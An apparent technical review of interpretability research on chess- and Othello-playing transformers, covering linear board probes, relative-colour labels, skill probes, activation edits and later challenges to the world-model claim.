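The table gives the best accuracies, in percent, from the January post and the paper. The skill columns show the results for a second probe, which predicts the players' strength.

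| Network | Board, post | Board, paper | Skill, post | Skill, paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, Lichess games | 98.0 | 99.1 | 88.0 | 88.6 |
| 16 layers, Lichess games | 98.6 | 99.6 | 89.2 | 90.5 |
| 16 layers, Stockfish games | 99.2 | – | – | – |
| 8 layers, untrained | 70.8 | 75.0 | 65.8 | 70.2 |
| 16 layers, untrained | 70.6 | 74.7 | 66.5 | 69.3 |

The board state recovered from the smaller network was most accurate at layer 5, while the larger network needed 11 layers to reach the same accuracy. Karvonen had expected a network to work out the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move. He suggested that the larger network calculates many things in parallel.

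The untrained networks score over 70% because much of a chessboard is predictable. Many squares are empty, and some pieces stay on their starting squares for most of the game. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), a study of sparse autoencoders that Karvonen co-wrote, reports a stricter test that excludes empty squares and pieces that are still on their starting squares. The exclusion lowered a linear probe's F1 score only from 0.99 to 0.98, so the probe is not relying on those easy squares.

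A commenter on the forum version of *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* raised another problem with accuracy per square. A probe with 99.2% accuracy makes about one mistake for every two boards, so it might get only half of all positions completely right. The paper's 99.6% accuracy halves the number of mistakes, but up to a quarter of positions could still contain one.

### Is it really "mine" and "theirs"?

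The evidence that the chess networks use relative colour is weaker than the evidence from Othello. The accurate probes each cover only one player's turns, so, as in Othello, they can't distinguish relative from absolute colour. Karvonen also trained a probe for white and black pieces on both players' turns, and it reached only 86% accuracy, which is the useful evidence for relative colour.

This is roughly what one would expect if a probe recognised the pieces but couldn't combine ownership with the turn. With 24 pieces on the board, for example, guessing every piece's colour would give 81% accuracy. A chess probe can do somewhat better than guessing because a piece's square is a clue to its colour, as with a pawn on a2, which is usually white.

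Neither the post nor the paper reports the two more direct tests used in Othello: applying a probe trained on one player's turns to the other's, and training a single relative-colour probe on all turns. The paper states that relative labels require separate probes, although Nanda and colleagues had already used one probe for all turns. The 86% result makes relative colour the best explanation, but either test would strengthen the case.

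### Reading the strength of the players

Human games, unlike random ones, are played by people of different skill, so a network that estimates the players' skill should predict their moves better. The Lichess data include each player's Elo rating, so Karvonen could train a linear probe to predict White's rating from the network's activations between turns 25 and 35.

The first version predicted the rating as a number. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 on an untrained network. The comparison wasn't very informative because most games fell between 1550 and 1900, so any guess near the middle of that range would be fairly close. He then had the probe classify players as either below 1550 or above 2050. It classified 90.5% of them correctly on the larger network and 69.3% on its untrained counterpart.

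The second task is much easier because it leaves out the range containing most players. A probe that separates players rated 1500 from those rated 2100 may fail to separate 1700 from 1900. Karvonen also acknowledged in the January post that the probe might detect something correlated with skill rather than skill itself. Probe accuracy alone can't rule this out, because chess skill has no exact correct value to check against, as the piece on a square does.

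The skill probe was most accurate at the last layer, and the board probe at an earlier one. Karvonen hypothesizes that the network computes the board and a range of possible moves while separately estimating the players' strength, and that this estimate affects the choice of move near the network's final layer. He could not explain why skill probes on untrained networks also improved with depth.

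### Deleting a piece

Karvonen tested whether the networks use their internal representation of the board by removing one piece from it. He found the network's most likely move, then subtracted a multiple of the probe's vector for the moving piece on its square, much as in the vector edits on Othello-GPT. He drew five moves from the edited network and checked whether they were legal on a board without that piece. This choice of piece made the test demanding, because deleting a random piece would have left most of the predicted moves legal. The table gives the percentage of legal moves over 5,000 positions.

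| Network | Unedited, piece removed from board | Edited, piece removed from board | Edited, original board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0 | 90.4 | 81.8 |
| 16 layers | 40.5 | 92.0 | 85.4 |

After the edit, 14.6% of the larger network's moves were illegal on the original board, compared with 8.0% on the altered one. At least 6.6% of its moves were therefore legal only because the piece was gone, for example because another piece moved onto the vacant square. The paper doesn't calculate this figure, but it suggests that the later layers respond to the altered board. An edit that merely discouraged the network from moving the removed piece would also score well in the middle column, since most other moves stay legal, but the network's moves should then have stayed legal on the original board too, as 99.9% were before the edit.

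The chess edits look less reliable than the Othello ones. In Othello, adding vectors left mistakes in at most 5% of cases when flipping a disc and at most 1% when erasing one. In chess, 8% of individual moves were illegal, so if the errors were spread evenly, about a third of the positions would have at least one illegal move among the five sampled. But the two tests measure different things. The Othello score compares the most probable moves with the full list of legal ones, whereas the chess score includes unlikely moves that come up in sampling and doesn't measure whether the network finds all the newly legal moves.

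Part of the shortfall comes from the strength of the edit. When Karvonen tried a range of strengths for each position and kept one that gave legal moves, the rate rose to about 98%. This is an upper limit because the method uses the correct answer to choose the strength. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* also shows that after he deleted a white pawn from c2, the probe's readout of the other white pawns became less distinct, so the edit had disturbed more than one square.

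Karvonen tried more elaborate methods, including gradient descent on the activations, but simple subtraction worked best. Adding the vector for an empty square lowered the success rate, although the same kind of edit had been the most successful in Othello. He does not explain the difference.

He also edited the smaller network one layer at a time. The rate of legal moves on the altered board was 7.7% after the first layer, 85.5% after the fifth, and 42.5% after the eighth. Without an edit it was 41.0%, so an edit of that strength after the first layer must have damaged the network's play, while an edit after the last layer had almost no effect. Li and colleagues, and later Hazineh and colleagues, had found the same pattern in Othello.

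### Making the network play better or worse

To change the model's skill, Karvonen subtracted the probe's low-skill vector from its high-skill vector and added the result to the residual stream. He also tried a vector that needs no probe, the difference between the average activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. This second vector worked slightly better and produced the win rates below, in percent, against the lowest level of Stockfish. Each figure comes from 5,000 games, and "random start" means the game began with 20 random moves.

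| Network and start | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

When games opened with 20 random moves, the larger network's win rate fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. Karvonen proposed that the network was imitating weak players, not that it had learned only the surface patterns of ordinary games, because random opening moves look like the work of people who can't play. His skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill, and adding the skill vector restored about half of the lost performance.

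A commenter on the forum version objected that random openings might push every game towards an even result, whoever is playing. Karvonen tested this by having a stronger level of Stockfish play a weaker one. The stronger side won 81.2% of games both from the normal start and after 20 random moves, so random openings don't generally erase an advantage.

Lower win rates after subtracting the vector are weaker evidence, because many changes to a network would make it play worse. Karvonen required over 98% of the edited networks' moves to be legal, which rules out severe damage, but he reports no comparison with a random vector of the same size. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a case study of pieces that can't move without exposing their king, shows why such controls matter. One of its controls was an edit along a placebo direction for a broader concept, and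 the results gave reason for caution about what the original edit had shown. Damage can't easily account for Karvonen's positive edits, though, since they more than doubled the larger network's win rate after a random start.

### From post to paper

The paper's main addition was the interventions. Karvonen had written in the January post that they would strengthen his evidence but that he had run out of time. They allowed him to claim that the networks use information about the board and player skill, whereas the probes had shown only that the networks contain it.

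He also found a mistake in the post's results against Stockfish. His code had counted games still in progress after about 180 moves as draws. When he had Stockfish judge the final positions, 77% of them were wins for Stockfish. He corrected the post and said the error didn't affect his Elo estimate. For the paper, he measured playing strength over 1,000 games instead of 100.

The paper's higher board accuracy is harder to interpret. Accuracy rose by one point for the 16-layer network trained on human games but by about four for the untrained network, so some of the improvement may come from a change in how he measured it. The 99.2% in the post's main text came from the network trained on Stockfish games. The paper leaves that network out, so all its results come from networks trained on human games, which makes its claim about those games clearer.

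The paper also drops the comparison with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, whose chess play, at about 1800 Elo, had helped inspire the project. A more important omission is the 86% result for white and black pieces. The paper relies on the Othello work to justify relative labels, so the most direct evidence that they suit chess is in the technical notes to a blog post. The paper also introduces a small error, giving the size of the random Othello training set as 16 million games instead of the 20 million correctly stated in the post.

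Karvonen's post showed that the Othello finding extends to a different game, to human play, and to text that the network reads one character at a time. Unlike Nanda's post, it didn't overturn a published claim, because Toshniwal and colleagues had studied only their chess models' behaviour, not how the models represented the board internally. The result also fits Karvonen's guess that the championship Othello network had seen too few games, but it isn't a clean test because he changed the game as well as the amount of data.

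### A challenge from 2026

Later work addresses questions Karvonen left open. Mei's 2025 workshop paper, *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, proposed an algorithm that a network trained on PGN text could use to work out the board. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) trains networks to output the full position after every move. This measures how well a network design can track a board, but not whether it would learn to do so from predicting moves alone.

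The most serious challenge comes from Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 chess networks, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, on random games and on human and computer games, including data that Karvonen had used. They call a network sound if its top choice is legal after every possible legal sequence of moves, and they found that none of the 24 was sound.

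Their most effective method was an opponent that always picks the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Against the network trained on Lichess games in the usual way, this opponent succeeded in about 39% of games that began with ordinary openings and 86% of games that began with 30 random moves by each player. A network trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games even without an unusual opening.

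These results are consistent with a legal-move rate of 99.8%, because one illegal move in a long game against a hostile opponent counts as a failure. However, they limit how much Karvonen's explanation of the random starts can account for. Imitating weak players could make a network choose bad moves, but it shouldn't produce illegal ones, since weak players' games on Lichess contain only legal moves. Some of the networks' trouble with unfamiliar positions must come from gaps in what they have learned.

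Balogh and Jelasity go further and conclude that in most of their networks the board a probe reads has no causal role in the next prediction. They compared the gradient showing which changes to the activations would alter the probe's board with the gradient showing which would alter the predicted move. The two were almost perpendicular in every network. An opponent that chose moves to confuse the probe was also less effective against the Lichess network than one that played at random.

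Neither test refutes Karvonen's intervention results, because both used probes on the last layer, where only the final scoring matrix is left to apply. His edits had almost no effect there either, although they worked well in the middle of the network. A network could use the board in its middle layers to choose a move and still carry an unused copy to the last layer, in which case the gradients would be perpendicular.

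They also found that when the opponent that targeted the probe provoked an illegal move from the Lichess network, the move was legal on the probe's board only 19% of the time. In the other 81%, the network carried enough information about the board to rule the move out but played it anyway. This fits the incomplete success of Karvonen's edits. The internal board influences which moves these networks play, but they sometimes play moves it rules out.

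## Later tests of the linear board, 2024 to 2026

Later studies that measured the linear board directly have all confirmed it. Researchers repeated the probes on the original network, trained new networks, and changed the rules of the game, and linear probes could read relative colour each time. Researchers still disagree about how the network computes the board and whether a readable board amounts to a world model.

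### A board without flips as a yardstick

Many tiles are easy to predict, so a probe's accuracy means little without knowing how well simple guesses from the move list would do. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this for Othello-GPT. Garg trained a predictor that never saw the network's activations, only simple facts about the moves, such as which squares had been played, by which player, and how long ago. This amounts to knowing the board as it would look if discs never flipped. The predictor got about 80% of tiles right, which Garg calls the floor. The ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board. A probe's score is the share of the gap it closes:

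U = (accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

| Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, absolute colour | 74.5% | 80% | −30% |
| Nonlinear, absolute colour | 89.2% | 80% | 45% |
| Linear, relative colour | 98.6% | 81% | 92% |
| Nonlinear, relative colour | 98.5% | 81% | 92% |

The linear probe for black and white does worse than a predictor that ignores flips. Its 74.5% is close to what a probe would get given only which tiles were full and whose turn it was. The last row compares nonlinear and linear probes for relative colour, which the BlackboxNLP paper had not done. The nonlinear probe does no better, so there is no sign of extra board information in a nonlinear form.

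Garg's nonlinear probe for absolute colour probably closed only 45% of the gap because it had too few examples to learn to combine ownership with the turn. Garg trained on only about 4,700 positions per square and describes the accuracies as lower bounds. With far more data, Nanda and colleagues' nonlinear probe reached 98.7% accuracy, which would close more than nine tenths of the same gap. Garg's linear probe for relative colour doesn't have to learn this combination, and it did well with the same small sample.

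Two other measurements agree with Garg's. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) got 99.4% to 99.5% with linear probes on the last three layers of the original network. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) reported 99%.

### Editing whose turn it is

The XOR explanation for why linear probes failed with black and white labels requires the network to store linearly both whose turn it is and whether each disc belongs to the current player. Most studies probed only for ownership. Baldwin, at the University of Chicago in 2024, also probed for the turn, using a network he had trained on five million random games. His linear probes predicted which colour would play next with over 99% accuracy. The directions for "Black to play" and "White to play" were almost exact opposites, as expected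 if the network stores the turn as a single signed number.

The probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence, because whose turn it is nearly always depends only on whether the number of moves played is odd or even. Baldwin therefore edited the network's activations. In one example, with White to move, he added the "Black to play" direction after layer 1. The network then predicted almost exactly the moves Black could have made, plus two illegal ones.

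The board probes suggested where the two mistakes came from. Editing the turn didn't change the board reading at once. Over the middle layers, the network swapped "mine" and "theirs" on most tiles but not all, which suggests that it uses the turn to work out who owns each disc. Edits to the turn worked consistently except in the first several moves of a game, and later layers needed larger vectors. That also fits the relative-colour account, because once the board is represented as "mine" and "theirs", the network no longer needs information about which player is Black.

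Baldwin also tried replacing the whole board at once. If W is the probe's matrix and b lists the desired scores for all 64 tiles, the new residual stream is

x′ = W⁺b

where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. This overwrites everything in the vector at the latest move, including anything the board probe doesn't read. He expected the network's output to become incoherent. Instead, its predictions mostly followed the new board. Over roughly 28,000 such edits, the error was lowest after layers 4 and 5, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6. The middle layers evidently need little at that position besides the board, though attention can still bring in information from earlier moves.

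Smaller edits sometimes affected other squares. When Baldwin flipped a disc on A1, which should have left the legal moves unchanged, the board reading for B2 also flipped, and the network gave a low probability to the legal move B4. The probe's directions for neighbouring squares overlap, but Baldwin couldn't tell whether the network itself stores those squares in overlapping directions or the probe had learned that neighbouring discs tend to match.

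His last experiment shows that high probe accuracy guarantees little. He generated games in which each player favoured one corner of the board, choosing the legal move nearest to it 80% of the time, and trained a new network on them. Linear probes identified the favoured corner with up to 99% accuracy. But probes for the same feature reached 93% on the network trained on unbiased games, since a cluster of discs in one corner reveals the preference. Editing the preference worked only partly. The edit immediately disrupted the board reading, later layers restored it, and the network kept some of its old preference. This counts against assuming that any feature a linear probe can read can also be edited on its own. It doesn't affect the evidence for "mine" and "theirs", where the edits do work.

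### Changing the rules

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks of the same size on altered versions of Othello. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs it outflanks. In DelFlank, outflanked discs disappear instead of changing colour, and a player may place a disc on any square next to one of their own. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were accurate in every version.

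DelFlank is the most informative case because its discs never change colour. If networks adopted relative colour only to cope with flipping, they would have less reason to use it there. The success of relative-colour probes in DelFlank suggests that networks use relative colour because the rules are the same for both players, although comparing these probes with ones trained on black and white labels would be a better test.

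Chawla and colleagues also trained single networks on two games at once. A probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as the other game's own probe. In another version, they kept the rules of Othello but scrambled the names of the squares. The directions for the two sets of names were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03. After one rotation of the whole space, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled directions treated the same way. So changing how the moves are written changes the directions but preserves their arrangement relative to one another.

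### Finding the directions without labels

Nanda found the right labels by noticing a pattern in one neuron, which is hard to repeat on demand. A sparse autoencoder might remove the need to guess. It learns a large set of directions d and rewrites each activation vector as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where the strengths f are never negative and nearly all of them are zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active directions, and it uses no labels. If the network stores "D1 is theirs" as a direction, the autoencoder might find that direction unaided.

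In 2024, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues published a forum report titled *Sparse autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT*. Their autoencoder recovered only one in twenty of the features that linear probes trained on labelled data had identified almost perfectly. The 180 features presumably represent three states for each of the 60 playable squares.

Later that year, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* introduced a benchmark for such methods based on board games. Cao and colleagues used it in 2026 to compare eight types of autoencoder on Othello-GPT. The benchmark has two scores, coverage and reconstruction. Coverage is the F1 score of the single learned direction that best predicts a given state of a given tile, averaged over all tiles and states. For reconstruction, each direction is labeled with every tile state it predicts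 with at least 95% precision, and the score measures how well the board can be rebuilt from all the labels together.

Coverage reached only about 0.5. The measurement left out empty tiles but still divided by all 192 tile states, so the highest possible score was 0.667. A score of 0.5 therefore corresponds to an average F1 of about 0.75. Reconstruction varied from 0.46 to 0.94 among autoencoders with similar numbers of active directions. In the best autoencoders, the directions together represent most of the board, even though individual directions match single tiles less well.

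A direction that responds to a combination of tiles would produce this difference. For example, a direction that is active only when D1 is theirs and E2 is mine predicts both tiles with high precision, so it helps to reconstruct the board. But it misses every position where only one of those conditions holds, so its coverage score is low. Training for sparsity may encourage such combinations, because an average board has 34 discs, and a dictionary with a separate direction for each disc would need about 34 active at once just to represent the board.

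These studies bear on whether researchers can find features without knowing them in advance. They don't weaken the evidence for the linear board, because editing with the probe directions works whether or not an autoencoder finds them. The benchmark also scores autoencoders on "mine" and "theirs", the labels Nanda had already found, so a high score shows that the method can recover known features, not whether anyone would have recognised them in 2022.

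### Many local rules

Linear probes show how the network represents the board, but not how it computes that representation. In a 2024 forum post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues argued that it uses many local rules. According to a summary by Cao and colleagues, Lin's group found a neuron in an early layer that fires after a particular outflanking move and updates the board representation so that the captured discs change owner. The group also found that legal moves gained probability gradually across the layers, much as Lee had found for the BlackboxNLP paper.

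Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for such rules. They fitted a decision tree to predict each neuron's activation from the true board, then turned the tree into a list of alternatives, each a set of conditions on tiles. A user can enter a rule and get back the neurons that match it. Neurons for the outflanking condition were concentrated in layers 5 and 6. Karvonen and Can Rager co-wrote both this paper and the forum post, so the paper extends the post's argument but doesn't test it independently.

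A list of local rules can be exact, even though the word "heuristics" suggests rough shortcuts. From a corner, for example, a disc can outflank along three lines of seven squares, and each line allows a run of one to six enemy discs, which makes 18 patterns. The 60 playable squares have 960 patterns in total. A network that detected all of them and checked that the square was empty would apply the rule for legal moves perfectly. Each of Othello-GPT's layers has 2,048 neurons, and the neuron that led Nanda to relative colour roughly matches one of these patterns. Rule-like neurons in the later layers are therefore compatible with a network that uses its board correctly.

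Local rules are more informative about the earlier step, in which the network computes the board from the moves. No comparably short list of rules determines a disc's owner directly from the moves, because each move's effect depends on the board at the time. If the network uses many separate rules for this step, they may not cover some situations. That would allow for the late-game shortcuts that Nanda and colleagues suspected.

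Othello-GPT usually updates the right disc, whatever method it uses. Cao and colleagues collected 1,000 positions in which the next move flipped exactly one disc. They compared each with a second run in which the same player made a different legal move that left that disc alone. The probe's score for "mine" over "theirs" on that disc differed by about 14 between the two runs, which on the probe's logarithmic scale changes the odds by a factor of about a million. The two runs shared every move but the last, so the difference must come from that move.

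The local-rules account concerns how the network computes and uses the board. It does not change the finding about "mine" and "theirs", but it weakens the idea that the network uses one general procedure for Othello.

### Whether the board is a coherent world model

A network might hold a readable board and still behave inconsistently. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for such inconsistency. If two openings lead to the same board, the same moves are legal afterwards, so a network with a coherent model should accept the same continuations after both. By Cao and colleagues' account, a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games failed this test, predicting moves after one opening that it rejected after another with the same board. When the experimenters replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones,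 most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems.

Cao and colleagues conclude that legal predictions and board probes can both be nearly perfect while a network mostly memorises. The Othello evidence doesn't quite support this, because the championship network was far from perfect on both measures in Li and colleagues' tests. The network trained on random games had the nearly perfect scores, and it passed.

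The model does make illegal moves when it plays whole games. Cao and colleagues had it generate 1,000 games by sampling each move from its own probabilities, and 885 contained no illegal moves. The error rate was roughly one move in 500. This is higher than the 0.01% that Li and colleagues reported because they checked only the model's top choice, while sampling occasionally picks an improbable move.

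In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a trained network assumes when it learns something new from a small amount of data.

1. Assign each board a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. Fine-tune the network on a small set of move lists with these labels.
3. Record its predictions for move lists that weren't in the set.
4. Repeat with many random labellings.

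If the network organises games by their boards, it should always make the same prediction for two move lists that lead to the same board, and often make different predictions for lists that lead to different boards. The Othello networks instead tended to group games by their set of legal next moves rather than by the full board. Two different boards can have the same legal moves, as when Baldwin flipped the disc on A1.

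Vafa and colleagues note that their test doesn't depend on how the discs are labelled, because it checks only whether two boards are the same. They cite Nanda and colleagues' two labellings as an example of how ordinary probes do depend on the labels. Their claim holds for Othello, with one small exception. If somebody has passed, two positions can have all colours reversed and the other player to move, which makes them identical in relative colour but different in absolute colour. Without a pass, the same player must be to move in both positions, because they have the same number of discs.

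The finding is a serious result about what Othello-GPT carries over to new tasks, and it revives the old objection that the network represents only which moves are legal. But it doesn't show that the network lacks a representation of the board. The last layers convert the board into scores for moves, and fine-tuning may rely on the output of those layers. The random labels are also unusually hard to learn because they depend on all 64 tiles. A label that depended on one tile, such as who owns e5, would be much easier to learn, and a linear probe in effect tests for such a label. Garg's probes learned these single-tile labels from a few thousand positions and predicted them accurately in new games.

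Cao and colleagues found that linear probes could also detect illegal moves. They replaced one move in a game with an illegal one and trained a probe to tell from the network's activations whether the move was legal. The probe was right 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The network had seen only legal games in training, so the probe may partly be detecting that the input is unusual.

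### Comparing networks with each other

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) defend the idea that Othello networks learn the board but distrust the evidence from probes. They argue that a probe can pick up accidental correlations, that it doesn't show how the network arranges information as a whole, and that it misses spatial relations such as which squares are neighbours. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello: GPT-2, T5, BART, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5.

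Every model trained on all the random games had an illegal top choice less than 0.1% of the time. When a model had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to 2.8% to 6.2%. For championship games it was 21.9% to 37.2%. Earlier training on ordinary text usually didn't help and sometimes made the results worse.

Their main evidence comes from comparing models rather than from probes. They took the last hidden layer of two models on the same games, looked for a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's, and measured how similar the results were. They report similarities from 69.2% to 97.2%, although the abstract gives a figure of up to 99%. They consider this much stronger evidence for a board representation than the earlier probes.

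That is hard to accept, because the comparison doesn't involve the board. Two models that predict similar moves will probably have similar vectors in their last layer, even if neither has computed who owns each disc. Each model had also trained on only 20,000 games. At that stage, the ones trained on random games chose an illegal move 27% to 38% of the time, so their similarity is very unlikely to come from a shared, accurate representation of the board.

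Yuan and Søgaard's work shows that very different architectures can learn the rules from move lists alone. It also offers some evidence of spatial knowledge. In examples from their two best models, the square whose vector was most similar to that of the predicted move was next to it on the board. The work doesn't test "mine" against "black", so it neither supports nor weakens the correction.

### The linear representation hypothesis since 2023

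Lee and colleagues took up the question of spatial relations using linear probes themselves. An ordinary probe has 192 separate directions, one for each state of each tile, and nothing in it reflects that e5 and e6 are neighbours or that "mine" means the same thing on both. They trained a more constrained probe, based on what they call a tensor product representation, which scores square s and state c as

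score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

Here rₛ is a vector for the square, f_c is a vector for the state, and B is a small matrix computed linearly from the residual stream. For each square and state, the score is still a linear function of the activations.

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the ordinary one. Compressing the ordinary probe to the same size gave only 85%, so the saving depends on the shared structure. About 60% of the nearest neighbours among the square vectors were true neighbours on the board. Distances on the board explained 54% of the variation in similarity between the vectors, compared with 24% when the researchers replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards.

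Lee and colleagues could recover the ordinary directions almost exactly from the constrained probe. They suggest that linear directions may be projections of a richer structure, but they don't claim that the network stores squares and colours separately. Edits with both kinds of probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several tiles. However, the researchers tried many edit strengths for each position, so these results are probably better than a single fixed strength would give.

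Other work challenges the hypothesis more directly. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Engels and colleagues that found circular representations of the days of the week in language models, and later work that found a helix for numbers. In a circular representation, day k has the coordinates

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Neither coordinate means anything on its own, so the feature is the circle and not a direction. Yet a linear probe can read the day perfectly by using one direction for each day j. The score for day j is cos(2π(k − j)/7), which is largest when j is the correct day k. It would be wrong to infer seven independent features from this success, just as it was wrong to infer a nonlinear representation from the failure of a linear probe in Othello.

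*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) provides a sharper counterexample. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to repeat a list of tokens. The networks distinguished positions in the list by the size of the stored vectors rather than their direction. Larger networks also learned linear solutions. This refutes the strong claim that networks represent information only as directions, but it leaves open how often transformers use other representations.

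None of these counterexamples contradicts the mine/theirs result, because that result concerns one property in one family of networks. They limit the broader inference from Othello to networks in general, for which Nanda had claimed only moderate evidence.

Garg's comparison with simple predictors gives mixed results for language models. Linear probes on the largest version of Llama 2 predicted the locations of places around the world with an R² of 0.91, compared with 0.61 for a predictor that used only the spelling of their names. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction explains.) For places within New York City, the scores were 0.36 and 0.33. Probes for whether a statement is true also transferred between topics much better than the statement's wording could explain. Probes that predicted a user's age from a conversation were right 98% of the time, but so was a predictor that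 used only the words.

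## What refereeing missed and what the blog post supplied

The ICLR paper made four claims about Othello-GPT that can be judged separately, and only one of them was wrong.

| Claim in the ICLR paper | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The network tracks the board | A linear probe reads 99.6% of tiles correctly, and probes on a separately trained network do equally well | Stronger than before |
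| Linear probes fail on black and white | New probes on the same network got about 75% of tiles right | Stands |
| The board has no simple linear form | It has one when the labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty" | Wrong |
| The network uses its board to predict moves | Adding a vector left 0.10 errors per case, against 0.12 for the gradient method | Stands, with a simpler method |

Nanda wrote that a linear board representation "(slightly) strengthens" the evidence for the paper's main result, that a network trained to predict the next token can learn a model of the world. The linear representation is more than slight evidence against the earlier worry that a nonlinear probe was computing the board itself, since a linear probe could do very little of that computation.

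### How far "overturned" is the right word

"Overturned" is a fair description of what happened to the third claim. Li and colleagues called the nonlinearity essential, but it disappears when the researcher relabels the discs. If the ICLR paper meant only that black and white are a nonlinear function of the activations, the claim still holds. "Overturned" is too strong for the paper as a whole, since its main argument would have worked equally well with a linear board.

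The mistake still had practical consequences. In their conclusion, Li and colleagues hoped that nonlinear probes, along with their editing method and saliency maps, would be useful for studying language models. A researcher who followed this suggestion would respond to a failed linear probe by training a more powerful one. In Othello, that would have produced an accurate reading of the board and hidden the problem with the labels.

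The original authors have come closest to an official position in the BlackboxNLP paper, which Wattenberg co-wrote. In it, Nanda and colleagues deny that their results contradict the earlier ones. The two sets of measurements are compatible, but the new results do contradict the earlier claim about linearity.

### A later definition from the same authors

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who had co-written the ICLR paper, proposed a formal definition of a world model two years later in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025). They did so partly because they had seen heated arguments in which it wasn't clear what people disagreed about. Applied to Othello, their definition shows where the first paper went wrong.

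Let W be the world, here the game being played. An observation function α turns W into the network's input, the list of moves. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into activations. A world model is then a space M with two maps, φ from the world to M and g from the activations to M, such that

φ(W) = g(f₁(α(W)))

Applying φ to the game gives the same answer as applying g to the activations alone. Both maps must come from classes of simple functions that the researcher chooses beforehand. Otherwise g could compute the answer itself, and any network that preserved its input would count as having a world model.

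For Othello, g is the probe and φ is the choice of labels. The ICLR paper tried both linear and nonlinear g, but only one φ, which labels each square black, white or empty. If g must be linear, Othello-GPT has no accurate world model under that φ, but it has one when the labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty". If g may be a small two-layer network, which the definition also allows, it has an accurate world model under either φ. The paper found that a linear g failed with the black-and-white labels, and attributed the failure to the network rather than to that pair of maps.

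For a world model to count as "learned", Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also require that no equally simple function can get the same answer directly from the input. When the functions are linear, ownership meets this condition but occupancy doesn't. This formalizes the reason the ICLR paper gave in a footnote for not probing occupancy.

The 2025 paper describes the ICLR result as "a relatively concise mapping" from activations to boards. That passage doesn't say whether the mapping is linear, so it neither repeats nor withdraws the old claim. The definition draws heavily on linear probing, and the paper gives linear functions as the common case of a simple g. At least two of the original authors, Viégas and Wattenberg, now work with the corrected account. Their 2026 work with Andrew Lee on the tensor product probes starts from a linear board in relative colour.

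### What let the correction come so soon

The ICLR paper appeared as a preprint in October 2022. Nanda posted his correction five months later, before the conference met in May 2023.

Li and colleagues deserve some of the credit for the correction. Kenneth Li had released the network's weights, the games and the code, and Nanda wrote that his project would have been impossible without them. Nanda and his coauthors thanked the original authors for the same reason in the BlackboxNLP paper. Without the weights, Nanda would have had to train his own network, and finding a linear board there would not have shown that the original network had one too.

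He had also already written TransformerLens, a software library for recording and editing a network's activations, which he found very useful for the project. Someone without it could have had the same idea but needed far longer to test it. Even with the library, he estimated that he spent about four of his 20 hours on plots, partly because of bugs in the animations.

The post thanks Li, Wattenberg and David Bau, who co-wrote the ICLR paper, for comments and advice, along with Chris Olah. Nanda therefore had feedback from people whose work he was correcting, which ordinary refereeing seldom provides. They knew the experiment better than any outsider, though they also had a reason to defend it. By Nanda's account, Wattenberg had expected a nonlinear representation, so his decision to co-write the correction is good evidence that it persuaded a well-informed opponent.

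The linear representation hypothesis also gave Nanda a reason to doubt results that looked consistent. Olah had reportedly predicted a linear representation before anyone knew the answer, so the result tests the hypothesis better than an explanation invented afterwards would. But the hypothesis did not specify the features, which Nanda got from a single neuron.

Relying on a theory this way is risky because someone convinced that every representation is linear can respond to each failure by trying another set of labels, and with enough attempts some set may fit by accident. That is unlikely here because, according to Nanda's notes, he formed the idea from the neuron before he trained any probe, and the first split of the data he tried worked.

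### What a referee could reasonably have asked

The ICLR paper's checks are thorough, but nearly all of them test the main claim. The main exception, the 100 random seeds, couldn't have shown that the labels were the problem. A referee who focused on the title and the main argument would have found strong evidence for both.

It would be unfair to expect a referee to think of relative colour, since even Nanda, who distrusted the result from the start, had to look inside the network to find it. He later came across the same observation in Haoxing Du's analysis of networks that play Go, and the two lines of work had evidently developed independently.

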